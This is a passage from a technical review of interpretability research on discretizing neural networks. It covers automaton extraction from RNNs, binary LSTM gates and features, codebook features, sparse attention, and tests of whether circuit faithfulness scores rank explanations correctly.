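A fixed grid is also impractical for larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried q = 2 on networks with 50 or more state units. The extracted machines often had over 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

One extraction method starts with a single region of the network's state space and splits it only when necessary. A learning algorithm called L* uses the network's classifications of selected strings to build the smallest machine that fits them. The method then compares this machine with the one that the current regions imply. If the two classify a string differently, the method checks the network's classification to find which machine is wrong. If it is the L* machine, L* revises it using the string as a counterexample. If it is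 the machine from the regions, the method splits a region that grouped together two different network states.

On random ten-state languages over a three-letter alphabet, the extracted machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.9% of strings of length 1,000. Most of the machines had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. These networks were a favourable sample, because Weiss and colleagues kept only those with at least 99.9% accuracy on held-out strings.

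The method had more trouble with two other languages:

- **Balanced parentheses.** No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting. Each counterexample taught the machine one more level, and it reached a depth of eight before time ran out. It still agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, which shows how little a high average can reveal about deep nesting.
- **Simple email addresses.** A network with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets turned out to accept "25.net". L* proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random.

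Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent the email network. Their failed search still exposed mistakes that 2,000 test strings had missed. Later methods do well on the usual benchmark, the seven small "Tomita" languages. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) reports faithful machines for all seven, but none of these languages needs more than five states.

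### Kolen's objection

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that a machine extracted by dividing a network's state space into regions may reflect the observer's choice of regions rather than the network. By definition, two states of a machine are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Two activation vectors can be close without meeting this condition.

Kolen's example is a network with three state units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits. Using smaller regions only delays this spread. If the distance between two states doubles at every step, making the regions ten times smaller delays it by three or four steps.

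In a second example, a point moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer who records only whether the point is on the left or the right gets runs such as "rrrlll", whose lengths differ by at most one. Across all speeds, these runs form a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is more complex. The motion is the same in both cases, so the complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

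This second argument is a weaker objection to extraction, because the languages are this complex only because Kolen pools points that move at many different speeds. A point moving at one speed produces at most three kinds of run when there are two regions, or seven when there are three, and a finite-state machine can handle either list. The argument about diverging states applies directly to single networks.

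### Networks with stable clusters

Nearby states do not always diverge. For example, a unit that updates by h_new = tanh(2h) settles at about +0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value. If rounding moves it from 0.96 to 0.86, the error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02 after one step and to less than 0.004 after two. Binarizing such a unit is safe for inputs of any length, provided nothing pushes it across zero.

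Omlin and Giles found that activation vectors form clusters, which tend to be well separated in networks that have learned their language well. If each cluster stays together on every input, it meets Kolen's definition of a state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which two input sequences lead to exactly the same activation vector, so any further symbol takes both to the same next vector. If the vectors are only close, the network also has to shrink the differences between them, as the tanh unit does.

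Whether Kolen's objection holds therefore depends on the network, and long strings are a good test. The 99.9% agreement that Weiss and colleagues found at length 1,000 would be very unlikely if small differences kept growing. Omlin and Giles's networks were less stable, and the two researchers attribute the higher error on long strings to drift in the internal states. But the error was no higher at length 1,000 than at length 100. Perhaps a few of the networks had stopped following the correct state entirely while the others were stable.

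Some networks also learn languages that no finite-state machine can recognize, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. A finite-state explanation of such a network can be accurate only up to some input length or nesting depth.

### LSTM gates near 0 and 1

An LSTM is a recurrent network with three kinds of gate. A forget gate f controls how much of the memory c survives, an input gate i controls how much new content u enters, and an output gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network sees:

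c_new = f·c + i·u

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found that most forget and input gates in an ordinary translation model had values around 0.5, the middle of their range, so they did not act like on/off switches. They trained new models with random noise added to the inputs of these gates, which pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. Doing the same to the output gates lowered performance, perhaps because predictions need finer distinctions.

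They then compressed the models by rounding the *weights* that compute the forget and input gates. In the translation models, each of these weights could take only five values (0, ±0.5 and ±1).

| Task and measure | Ordinary gates: before, after | Near-binary gates: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| German to English (BLEU, higher is better) | 31.00, 21.97 | 31.95, 31.44 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 21.89, 16.03 | 22.43, 20.29 |
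| Predicting English text (perplexity, lower is better) | 52.8, 53.6 | 52.1, 52.8 |

Near-binary gates did not reduce performance before compression, and they made the translation models much more robust to it. This robustness is expected because the sigmoid function is flatter far from zero. If rounding the weights lowers a gate's input from 5 to 4, its output falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, whereas lowering the input from 0 to -1 reduces the output from 0.50 to 0.27.

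But the gates' outputs stayed graded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they are binarized. Even a forget gate of 0.98, which looks binary on a histogram, lets a stored value fade over many steps. Li and colleagues also observed that the forget gates had low average values mostly at function words, punctuation and clause boundaries, and they interpreted this as the model resetting its memory there. Setting each gate to exactly 0 or 1 and translating the same sentences would test that interpretation. A pattern of open and closed gates omits how far each gate is open, so it is not an exact description in the way that a ReLU on/off pattern with its formulas is.

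### Game-playing policies

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made a trained network's memory discrete. They trained a small autoencoder whose middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and +1, and inserted it where the memory passes from one step to the next. They added a second autoencoder of the same kind for the screen input, then fine-tuned the whole network to match the original's action probabilities. The ranges below cover four autoencoder sizes.

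| Atari game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States in the final machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |

The third column is the most relevant to explanation, because fine-tuning changes the network being explained. In Breakout, the score fell by at least 89% on insertion. Fine-tuning recovered about half of that loss, and Koul and colleagues traced the rest to rare situations. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue, and the discrete version never does.

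In three of the four successes, the policy did not have to combine memory with what was on the screen. The Pong machine reacts only to the current screen, the Freeway policy always moves up, and the Bowling policy ignores the screen and follows a fixed sequence of moves. Boxing is the only game where a policy used both memory and the screen and its discrete version came close to the original.

A small loss of accuracy can also make the explanation far longer. On one Tomita language, eight three-level units lowered accuracy from 100% to 95%, or 96% after fine-tuning, and the extracted machine had 115 states. With 16 units, accuracy stayed at 100% and the machine had four states. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) reports that merging can combine states that have different meanings, so the smallest machine isn't always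 the clearest.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) shows how thresholds affect agreement between a recurrent network and a finite-state machine paired with it. The network warns when an AI agent is about to fail, and the machine has 5 to 32 states on average. The machine keeps 90.9% of the network's score for ranking risky moments. On three benchmarks, the network also raised an alarm in 64–88% of the cases where the machine did. On a fourth, which had few test examples, this fell to 37–76% because each machine state covered moments on both sides of the network's continuous alarm threshold.

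### From recurrent networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, also turn the finite-state machine into code. For each of 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers, they trained the smallest recurrent network they could find that got every test answer right. They then looked for clusters in its states and searched for short formulas that reproduce the transitions between them.

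In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which encode the output digit and the carried digit. The resulting program is the addition method taught in school. Other networks store whole numbers at evenly spaced points. For example, subtracting 0.2 from states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. Rounding states to such a grid loses little, but the stored number would be lost if they were rounded to only two levels.

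The method produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Since the networks were also fully correct in testing, program and network agree on inputs like those tested, which Omlin and Giles's results could not guarantee. Some of the other networks were close to discrete, but noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. The method failed on others, such as those that find the most frequent number, because they store information in continuous variables. Michaud and colleagues excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate would probably be lower for ordinary, imperfect networks.

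### Recent gated models and expert routing

Language models that replace some or all attention layers with a recurrent memory use gates again. As in an LSTM, a forget gate multiplies the memory at every step. *SDG* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many of these models the gate depends only on the current token's representation, not on the memory. That should make it easier to describe than an LSTM's gate, but not necessarily easier to binarize. *ReGLA* (2025) found that its model's trained gates took a wide range of values, many well away from 1.

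None of this work from 2025 and 2026 tests binarized gates as explanations. The research on rounding aims to save memory, and it rounds the stored state to many levels but does not round the gates. *What Layers When* (2025) comes closest. It adds soft gates to a language model to decide which computations to skip, and uses their average values to indicate which tokens matter. It doesn't check whether on/off gates would predict the model's output. A direct test would binarize the forget gates of a trained model and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output as the text gets longer.

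Mixture-of-experts models have a gate that is already partly discrete. A router scores many small networks, called experts, runs only the top few on each token, and adds up their outputs with graded weights. The list of chosen experts is exact, since the others contribute nothing, but the layer's output also depends on the weights. In an example from *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), the word "The" goes to two experts with weights of 0.77 and 0.23. If their outputs were 4 and 0, the layer would produce 3.08. Treating both experts as "on" with equal weights would give 2, and keeping only the first would give 4.

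Even an intervention that changes the model's answer can be weak evidence for a label on the router. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked models whether a step in a solution was correct, and could read the right answer from the router's scores. Replacing those scores with ones recorded on another solution shifted the models' judgments more than random changes of the same size did. But scores from correct and wrong steps rarely had different effects on the same input. The router influenced the judgment, but apparently not by passing on whether the step was correct.

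## Training experiments with binary features and discrete attention

Inserting a step function into a trained network does damage partly because the rest of the network has not adapted to it, so training can reduce the damage. Researchers can leave the language model unchanged and train a dictionary of on/off features to describe it, or they can train the model itself to work with discrete parts. Changing the model usually loses less accuracy, but the explanation then describes a different model.

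### Binary dictionaries for an unchanged model

Quirke and colleagues trained binary features for two small open language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. Most of their experiments use skip-transcoders, which add a linear function of the MLP's input x to an ordinary transcoder:

output ≈ W_dec · Binarize(TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)) + W_skip·x + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest feature strengths on each token and sets the others to zero. An ordinary skip-transcoder uses the remaining strengths unchanged, while the binary version sets each positive strength to 1. Training still fits one "on" level per feature, because the vector that a feature adds to the output can have any length. A sigmoid-based straight-through estimator supplies the gradients.

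They then ran the language model with a transcoder in place of the MLP. Next-token prediction loss rose more with binary features than with continuous ones at the same k, though they show the size of the difference only in a graph. Binary features also explained less of the variance in the MLP's output. They trained both kinds of transcoder on the same data, so these differences reflect the faithfulness lost even when a transcoder is trained with binary features. They did not round the features of a trained continuous transcoder for comparison, so the results don't show how much training with binary features helped.

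### Interpretability scores and firing frequency

Quirke and colleagues scored each feature by giving Llama 3.1, another language model, 40 text excerpts on which the feature fired and asking it to explain the feature. Llama then used the explanation as it tried to distinguish 50 new excerpts on which the feature fired from 50 random ones on which it didn't. In a second test, called fuzzing, Llama judged whether the feature fired on a highlighted token. Each feature received an F1 score for each test.

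On SmolLM2-135M, binary features matched or beat continuous ones in fuzzing at every layer and every k tested. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fires, binary features often did worse because of a few features. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, with no recognizable pattern, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

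A single feature that fires often can dominate a weighted average. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 score of 0.9, and one fires on 60% of tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.895, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.47. The weighted average better reflects how much of the transcoder's activity a reader can understand.

A perfect score can overstate how well an explanation fits a feature. One binary feature had perfect scores with the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants" but failed to fire on several uses of that word. The scores didn't reflect these failures because the test's negative examples were random excerpts, which rarely contain the word.

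### Does the ambiguity reappear elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues conclude that binarizing features removes the ambiguity caused by weak activations, but the ambiguity returns in the form of high-frequency features. They suspect that some ambiguity can't be eliminated, though they say they cannot prove it. They advise against binary features for most purposes.

High-frequency features could arise if features encode a quantity like the digits of a binary number. Suppose the quantity takes whole values from 0 to 7. Three on/off features that add 4, 2 and 1 can reproduce all eight values. But the feature that adds 1 is on for 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it fires half of the time and has no sensible label. Seven features that each add 1, with meanings such as "at least 3", would be easy to label but could use up seven of the k features allowed on a token. Training with a tight limit on k might therefore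 produce the uninterpretable code. Quirke and colleagues don't test whether their high-frequency features work like this.

One of their experiments suggests that hard-to-explain features carry information the model uses. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and ablated one group at a time. All the groups had nearly the same effect on the loss, except for two with very high interpretability scores.

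The results for the larger model contradict the conclusion.

| SmolLM2-1.7B, F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features score better on all four measures, and the weighting lowers the fuzzing scores of continuous features more than those of binary features. These results come from one training run, compared with three for most results on the smaller model, so they don't overturn the earlier findings, but they are a reason to doubt that the problem is general.

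The other test is sparse probing, which trains small classifiers to detect concepts from a few features, and higher scores are better. "Fine-tuned" transcoders were trained further to match the language model's output probabilities. The Gumbel version picks one feature from each of k groups instead of the top k overall.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
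|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary features did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. But in the table, the plain binary version is ahead in three of the four layers and behind in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. Like the classifiers trained on binarized SAE features, these probes test the features and not the language model, so binary features can do better in probing and still cause a larger loss inside the model.

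### The Binary Autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, show that on/off features don't have to fire constantly. Their autoencoder has no top-k step. Each feature is 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and a penalty over each batch of training examples keeps the features sparse. If p is the share of examples on which a feature fires, its penalty is proportional to

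−p · log₂ p

This is 0.5 for a feature that fires on half the examples and 0.07 for one that fires on 1%. A second penalty discourages features from firing together. The top-k rule in Quirke and colleagues' transcoders limits how many features fire on each token, but a single feature can still fire on most tokens.

On artificial data made by adding up random subsets of r fixed vectors, the autoencoder's estimate of the information content was close to the correct r bits. Without the penalties, the estimate was clearly too high. Such data is the most favourable case for a binary dictionary, because every vector is either present or absent. On language models, Cho and colleagues report that the autoencoder produced no high-frequency features and a larger number of interpretable features than any method they compared it with. They count interpretable features with their own procedure, so the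 results can't be compared with Quirke and colleagues' F1 scores.

Rounding still loses information. To recover some of it, Cho and colleagues offer "more-bit decoding", which combines several on/off values into one graded value before reconstructing the activation. Four bits, for example, can distinguish 16 levels. They describe it as a trade-off between how cleanly the features separate and how much information survives. Once several bits stand for one magnitude, anyone explaining the model has to interpret that magnitude, which on/off features were supposed to make unnecessary. This fits a weaker version of Quirke and colleagues' conclusion, in which training can prevent high-frequency features but can't remove graded information without losing some accuracy.

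### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) directly compared a modified model with the unmodified original. They inserted a codebook, typically of 10,000 vectors called codes, after each attention head or MLP. The codebook replaces the activation with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Each code is either absent or present at a fixed length. With k = 8, the codebook passes on at most 91 bits per token, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384.

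They usually fine-tuned the whole model along with the codebooks. As a check, they also froze the model and trained only the codebooks, once with the normal prediction loss and once with only a reconstruction loss. The last column below gives the better of these two frozen results. All these codebooks are on attention heads.

| Task and measure | Without codebooks | Model fine-tuned | Model frozen |
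|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, next-token accuracy | 56.2% | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Wikipedia articles, next-token accuracy | 50.5% | 46.2% | 31.2% |
| Finite-state machine, valid transitions | 96.8% | 96.4% | 58.5% |

On Wikipedia articles, the frozen model lost 19 points and the fine-tuned one lost 4, so letting the model adapt avoided about three quarters of the loss. The gain on children's stories is misleading, because the same model reaches 59.3% when fine-tuned without codebooks. The exact gaps are uncertain because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every variant thoroughly, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the model changing to suit the codes rather than from the codes describing the original model well. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network.

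Codebooks can still raise a model's loss considerably. With eight codes per attention head, the 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model had a loss of 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the ordinary version. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as removing three fifths of the parameters. With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55.

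In the finite-state task, the measured loss again depends heavily on the metric. The model reads a sequence of two-digit states, each of which can be followed by only ten of the 100 possible states. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a version with codebooks on both attention heads and MLPs, and one active code per codebook. Its next-token accuracy was 45.3%, just below the ordinary model's 46.4%, but only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary model. Raising k, the number of active codes per codebook, to 128 increased the share of valid transitions to 95.8%, but left far more codes to explain on every token.

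The on/off description works well within the new network. Individual codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the MLP layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Changing only one MLP layer had much less effect. Because a code has no stronger or weaker "on" values to swap, the network passes part of the interchange test by construction. A code's label can still be wrong. In later layers, for example, some codes stood for several states with similar successors.

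### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict the model much further, so that its trained weights convert exactly into a readable program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that the residual stream consists of separate variables, each with a fixed list of possible values and its own coordinates. If a variable can take four values, the model stores the third as 0, 0, 1, 0. Training adjusts a probability distribution over discrete weights, and the program comes from choosing specific weights from that distribution at the end.

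Converting a model into a program loses nothing once the weights are discrete, but the restrictions on the model make good programs hard to learn. *Learning Transformer Programs* reports that training can work poorly on longer inputs and can produce programs that are longer than necessary. The models also use hard attention, which can express fewer functions than ordinary attention. Programmers can inspect the exact program with a debugger, but its logic may still be complicated and unintuitive.

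The program faithfully describes only the discrete model. The soft model used during training may behave differently, so researchers still have to measure the discretization gap.

### Training losses that make attention discrete

Ordinary training puts little pressure on attention to settle on one place. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, studied this with mosaics of five images. One image shows a car, plane or bird and determines the label, and the others are distractions. A focus network gives each image x_j a weight a_j, and a classifier predicts the label y. They compared three losses:

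soft: −log p(y | Σ a_j·x_j)

hard: −Σ a_j · log p(y | x_j)

marginal: −log Σ a_j · p(y | x_j)

Suppose the focus network gives the right image a weight of 0.6, and the classifier is certain about that image but guesses evenly among the three labels on the others. The hard loss is then 0.4 × log 3, or 0.44, and the marginal loss is 0.31. Both can fall further only if the right image gets more weight. The soft loss can approach zero with the weight still at 0.6, because the classifier can learn to recognize a car in the blended image.

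The trained models behaved accordingly. With the soft loss, they made confident predictions but often lacked confident focus. With the hard loss, they usually focused on a single image, though sometimes the wrong one, and their predictions were less confident. The marginal loss made both focus and predictions confident, but it requires running the classifier on every image, which becomes impractical when there are many possible combinations to attend to. Under the soft loss, focus improved quickly at first and then stalled, while the hard loss showed the reverse pattern, so Vashisht and Ramaswamy propose combining the two losses.

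These results help explain why argmax can harm a trained model that attends mostly to the right place. The model's later layers may have learned to use the blend that soft attention produces. The results also show that discrete attention does not guarantee a sensible explanation, since a model can put all its attention on the wrong image.

### Sparse attention at almost the same loss

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention partly discrete in existing language models. They put a gate on every connection between two tokens in every head:

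output_i = Σ_j A_ij · a_ij · v_j

Here a_ij is the ordinary attention weight, v_j is the value vector, and A_ij is a gate that is either 0 or 1, drawn at random with a probability that depends on the query and key. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. The algorithm gives more weight to prediction when the loss is above the target and more to closing gates when it is below.

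The gates remove connections without rounding the ones that remain. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first gate is open, the head outputs half of the first value. So the method binarizes whether a head attends to a token, but not how strongly. It is similar to the gated SAE in this respect. An explanation that treats open connections as "on" would still have a rounding loss.

GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and that of OLMo-7B, a larger open model, rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. These are perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%. The sparse GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections and the sparse OLMo 0.44%. In a 64-token text, 0.22% is about five of the 2,080 pairs of positions available to a GPT-2 head. Many tokens therefore attend to nothing in a given head, which top-k attention doesn't allow even with k = 1.

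Draye and colleagues also found smaller circuits in the sparse models. In a copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across their tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Attention sinks almost vanished in the later layers, perhaps because a head can close all its gates instead of putting its attention weight on a token where it does no harm.

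The prediction loss stayed nearly constant, but the circuits changed. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%. This overlap is hard to interpret because Draye and colleagues don't say how many heads they compared. Two random sets of 60 of GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by 42% on average, and two random sets of 20 by only 14%. For single connections within a head, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. Draye and colleagues, who did not set out to preserve the original circuits, conclude that sparse training reorganizes the computation instead of merely removing unimportant connections.

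*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention. For anyone who wants to explain the original model, the expense of fine-tuning is a smaller problem than the possibility that the fine-tuned model may work differently. A nine-head circuit may accurately describe how the sparse GPT-2 copies letters even if the original uses 61 heads.

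### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss, but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. The researchers therefore tried connecting a small sparse model directly to an existing dense one, to see whether it could serve as a readable substitute.

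They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. A bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. The training loss rewards four things:

- good next-token predictions by the sparse model;
- accurate translation in both directions;
- a low KL divergence from the dense model when the dense model runs the early layers and the sparse model finishes;
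- a low KL divergence when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

A four-layer model has eight such stages, which allow 256 mixtures of dense and sparse parts. Training covers only the mixtures with a single switch.

For the test, Gao and colleagues picked one channel from a circuit in the sparse model and calculated how its activation would differ on a contrasting prompt. They used the bridge to translate this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. In the first case, the channel distinguished double from single quotes, and the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The change sharply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In the second, the channel signalled that the current line of code should end in a colon. Making the change on a line ending in "return True" raised the probability of a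 colon, but the effect was weaker.

This is evidence that the dense model uses a similar distinction at a similar point, but much weaker evidence that both models compute it in the same way. The bridges compare activations between layers, so the activations can match perfectly even if one head computes the distinction in the sparse model and ten heads compute it together in the dense one. Steering is also a weak test, because steering with the average difference between the dense model's own activations on single-quoted and double-quoted prompts might change its answer just as well, without any sparse model. The evidence comes from only two cases, both with channels chosen by hand, in what Gao and colleagues call a preliminary exploration.

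Two other findings suggest some similarity between sparse and dense models. They tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points, and both make the bracket-counting errors on long lists. But models can share a weakness for different reasons, so neither finding shows that they work the same way.

A stricter test of the whole sparse circuit would remove everything outside it, use the bridge to translate the resulting activations into the dense model at each stage, and measure the KL divergence from the dense model's normal output. Repeating this without removing anything would show how much of the loss comes from the bridge itself.

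### Adding up the losses

An explanation of a retrained model can differ from the original model because the retrained model may behave differently and the explanation may misdescribe it. Match accuracy, the share of inputs on which two sets of answers agree, puts limits on the combined difference. If the retrained model gives the same answer as the original on 90% of inputs and the explanation matches the retrained model on 95%, the explanation matches the original on between 85% and 95%. Similar prediction loss doesn't show how often the retrained model agrees with the original, since models with equal losses can make different mistakes.

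Studies often report only how well the explanation fits the retrained model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that circuit scores from different replacement models aren't comparable if the replacements behave differently. They therefore compare circuits only when the losses of the complete replacements differ by at most 0.001. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't measure how closely a replacement agrees with the original model on each input.

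Yan and colleagues' own method tries to get sparse connections without training a new model. It approximates a weight matrix W as a product A·B of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The units keep their graded strengths and are not rounded to on or off. When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% as much training data. But small errors can accumulate when all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 are replaced, so for that test they fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The fine-tuning rewards correct next-token predictions, not agreement with GPT-2, so the full replacement can also start to behave differently from the model it is meant to explain.

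## Tests against known algorithms and on unfamiliar inputs

A binarized explanation can agree with a model on the prompts used to build the explanation and still be wrong. The model may compute its answers differently, or its answers may differ from the explanation's predictions on other inputs. Researchers need a model whose algorithm they already know to check the mechanism, and inputs unlike those used to fit the explanation to check its predictions.

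### Models with a known answer

Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of small transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. A "select" step specifies which positions each position reads from, an "aggregate" step averages the values found there, and an elementwise step works on one position at a time, as an MLP does. Because the compiler assigns each step to a component, researchers know the correct circuit in advance.

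Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two programs compiled into transformers. The first has two layers and outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". The second has three layers and reverses a list. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

Compiled models are an easy test because they are already close to discrete. In a RASP select step, one position either attends to another or does not, and the compiled attention weights come very close to this. Tracr also gives each variable its own coordinates, so a connection tends to carry either something the program needs or nothing useful. In a model with backup components, training can spread intermediate mask values across duplicates. Compiled models have few duplicates, so rounding their masks is unlikely to introduce much error.

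Even these models use some non-binary values. On the text "xaxx", the first program outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The recovered circuit shows which connections produce these fractions, but rounding them to 0 or 1 would make the output wrong. Recovering a circuit perfectly with on/off masks is therefore not evidence that its activations can be binarized.

InterpBench offers a harder test. It is a collection of small transformers, each trained to follow a specified circuit, so researchers know the correct circuit, but the weights come from training instead of a compiler.

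### When the score favours the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score itself on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks from ordinary trained models with published circuits: the John-and-Mary task, end years, Python docstrings and acronyms.

Each comparison is between two circuits with the same number of parts, so neither has an advantage in size. Each circuit's KL divergence from the full model is measured on 100 prompts. Its match accuracy is measured on 100 other prompts, with missing signals replaced by signals from other prompts. For end years, any later year counts as right instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence has the lower match accuracy. An uninformative score would misrank about half of the pairs.

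The table covers circuits that four search methods found on the four ordinary tasks. For the pairs of circuits that KL divergence misranks, it gives the average match accuracy lost by choosing the circuit that KL divergence ranks higher.

| Search method | KL with signals from other prompts: misranked, cost | KL with zero ablation: misranked, cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%, 1.82 points | 44.1%, 4.07 points |
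| EAP-IG | 24.4%, 1.10 points | 37.6%, 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6%, 0.87 points | 39.9%, 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP (learned masks) | 13.2%, 1.96 points | 42.9%, 11.75 points |

The largest loss, 11.75 percentage points, is for Edge-SP, which trains a mask on each connection and keeps the highest-ranked connections. Choosing by the score loses an average of about 5 points per pair (0.429 × 11.75) when we include the pairs that zero ablation ranks correctly. The average is about 0.3 points when ablation uses signals from other prompts instead of zeros. Much of Edge-SP's loss may come from the acronym task, where its circuits matched the model only 33% of the time on average.

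In the zero-ablation column, Geng and colleagues compute KL divergence by replacing signals with zeros, but they compute match accuracy by replacing them with signals from other prompts. Many of the misrankings in this column may arise because the two kinds of ablation disagree, as Miller and colleagues had already found. In the other column, both measures use the same ablation, so the misrankings come from chance variation between prompts and the difference between the measures.

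KL divergence and match accuracy can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the more likely one a probability of 0.55 on one prompt and 0.99 on another. Circuit A gives those same answers 0.45 and 0.99, while circuit B gives them 0.90 and 0.70. Circuit B picks the model's answer on both prompts and circuit A on only one, but the average KL divergence is 0.36 for B and 0.01 for A. Geng and colleagues would call this pair misranked, although circuit A's probabilities are much closer to the model's.

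A second experiment gives a better idea of how serious the misrankings are. Geng and colleagues replaced between one part and 75% of the parts in each known or published circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. On the four ordinary tasks, with signals from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of altered circuits. The median loss from a misranking was 1 point, or one prompt in a hundred, and only 12% of misrankings led to a loss of 5 points or more. With zero ablation, the median loss was 14 points, and 65% of misrankings led to a loss of at least 5. On end years, zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, about as many as random choice would.

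The clearest failure is on an InterpBench model, where zero ablation gave an altered circuit a better score than the correct one in 72% of comparisons, even though the altered circuit's match accuracy was 61 points lower on average. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain this result, since the correct circuit matches the model 99.9% of the time.

Geng and colleagues think the misrankings occur because replacing the missing signals changes what the remaining components receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's real signals outside the two circuits. In 96 cases, some restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough. But the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so some of the corrections may be luck. Running the same search on correctly ranked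 pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

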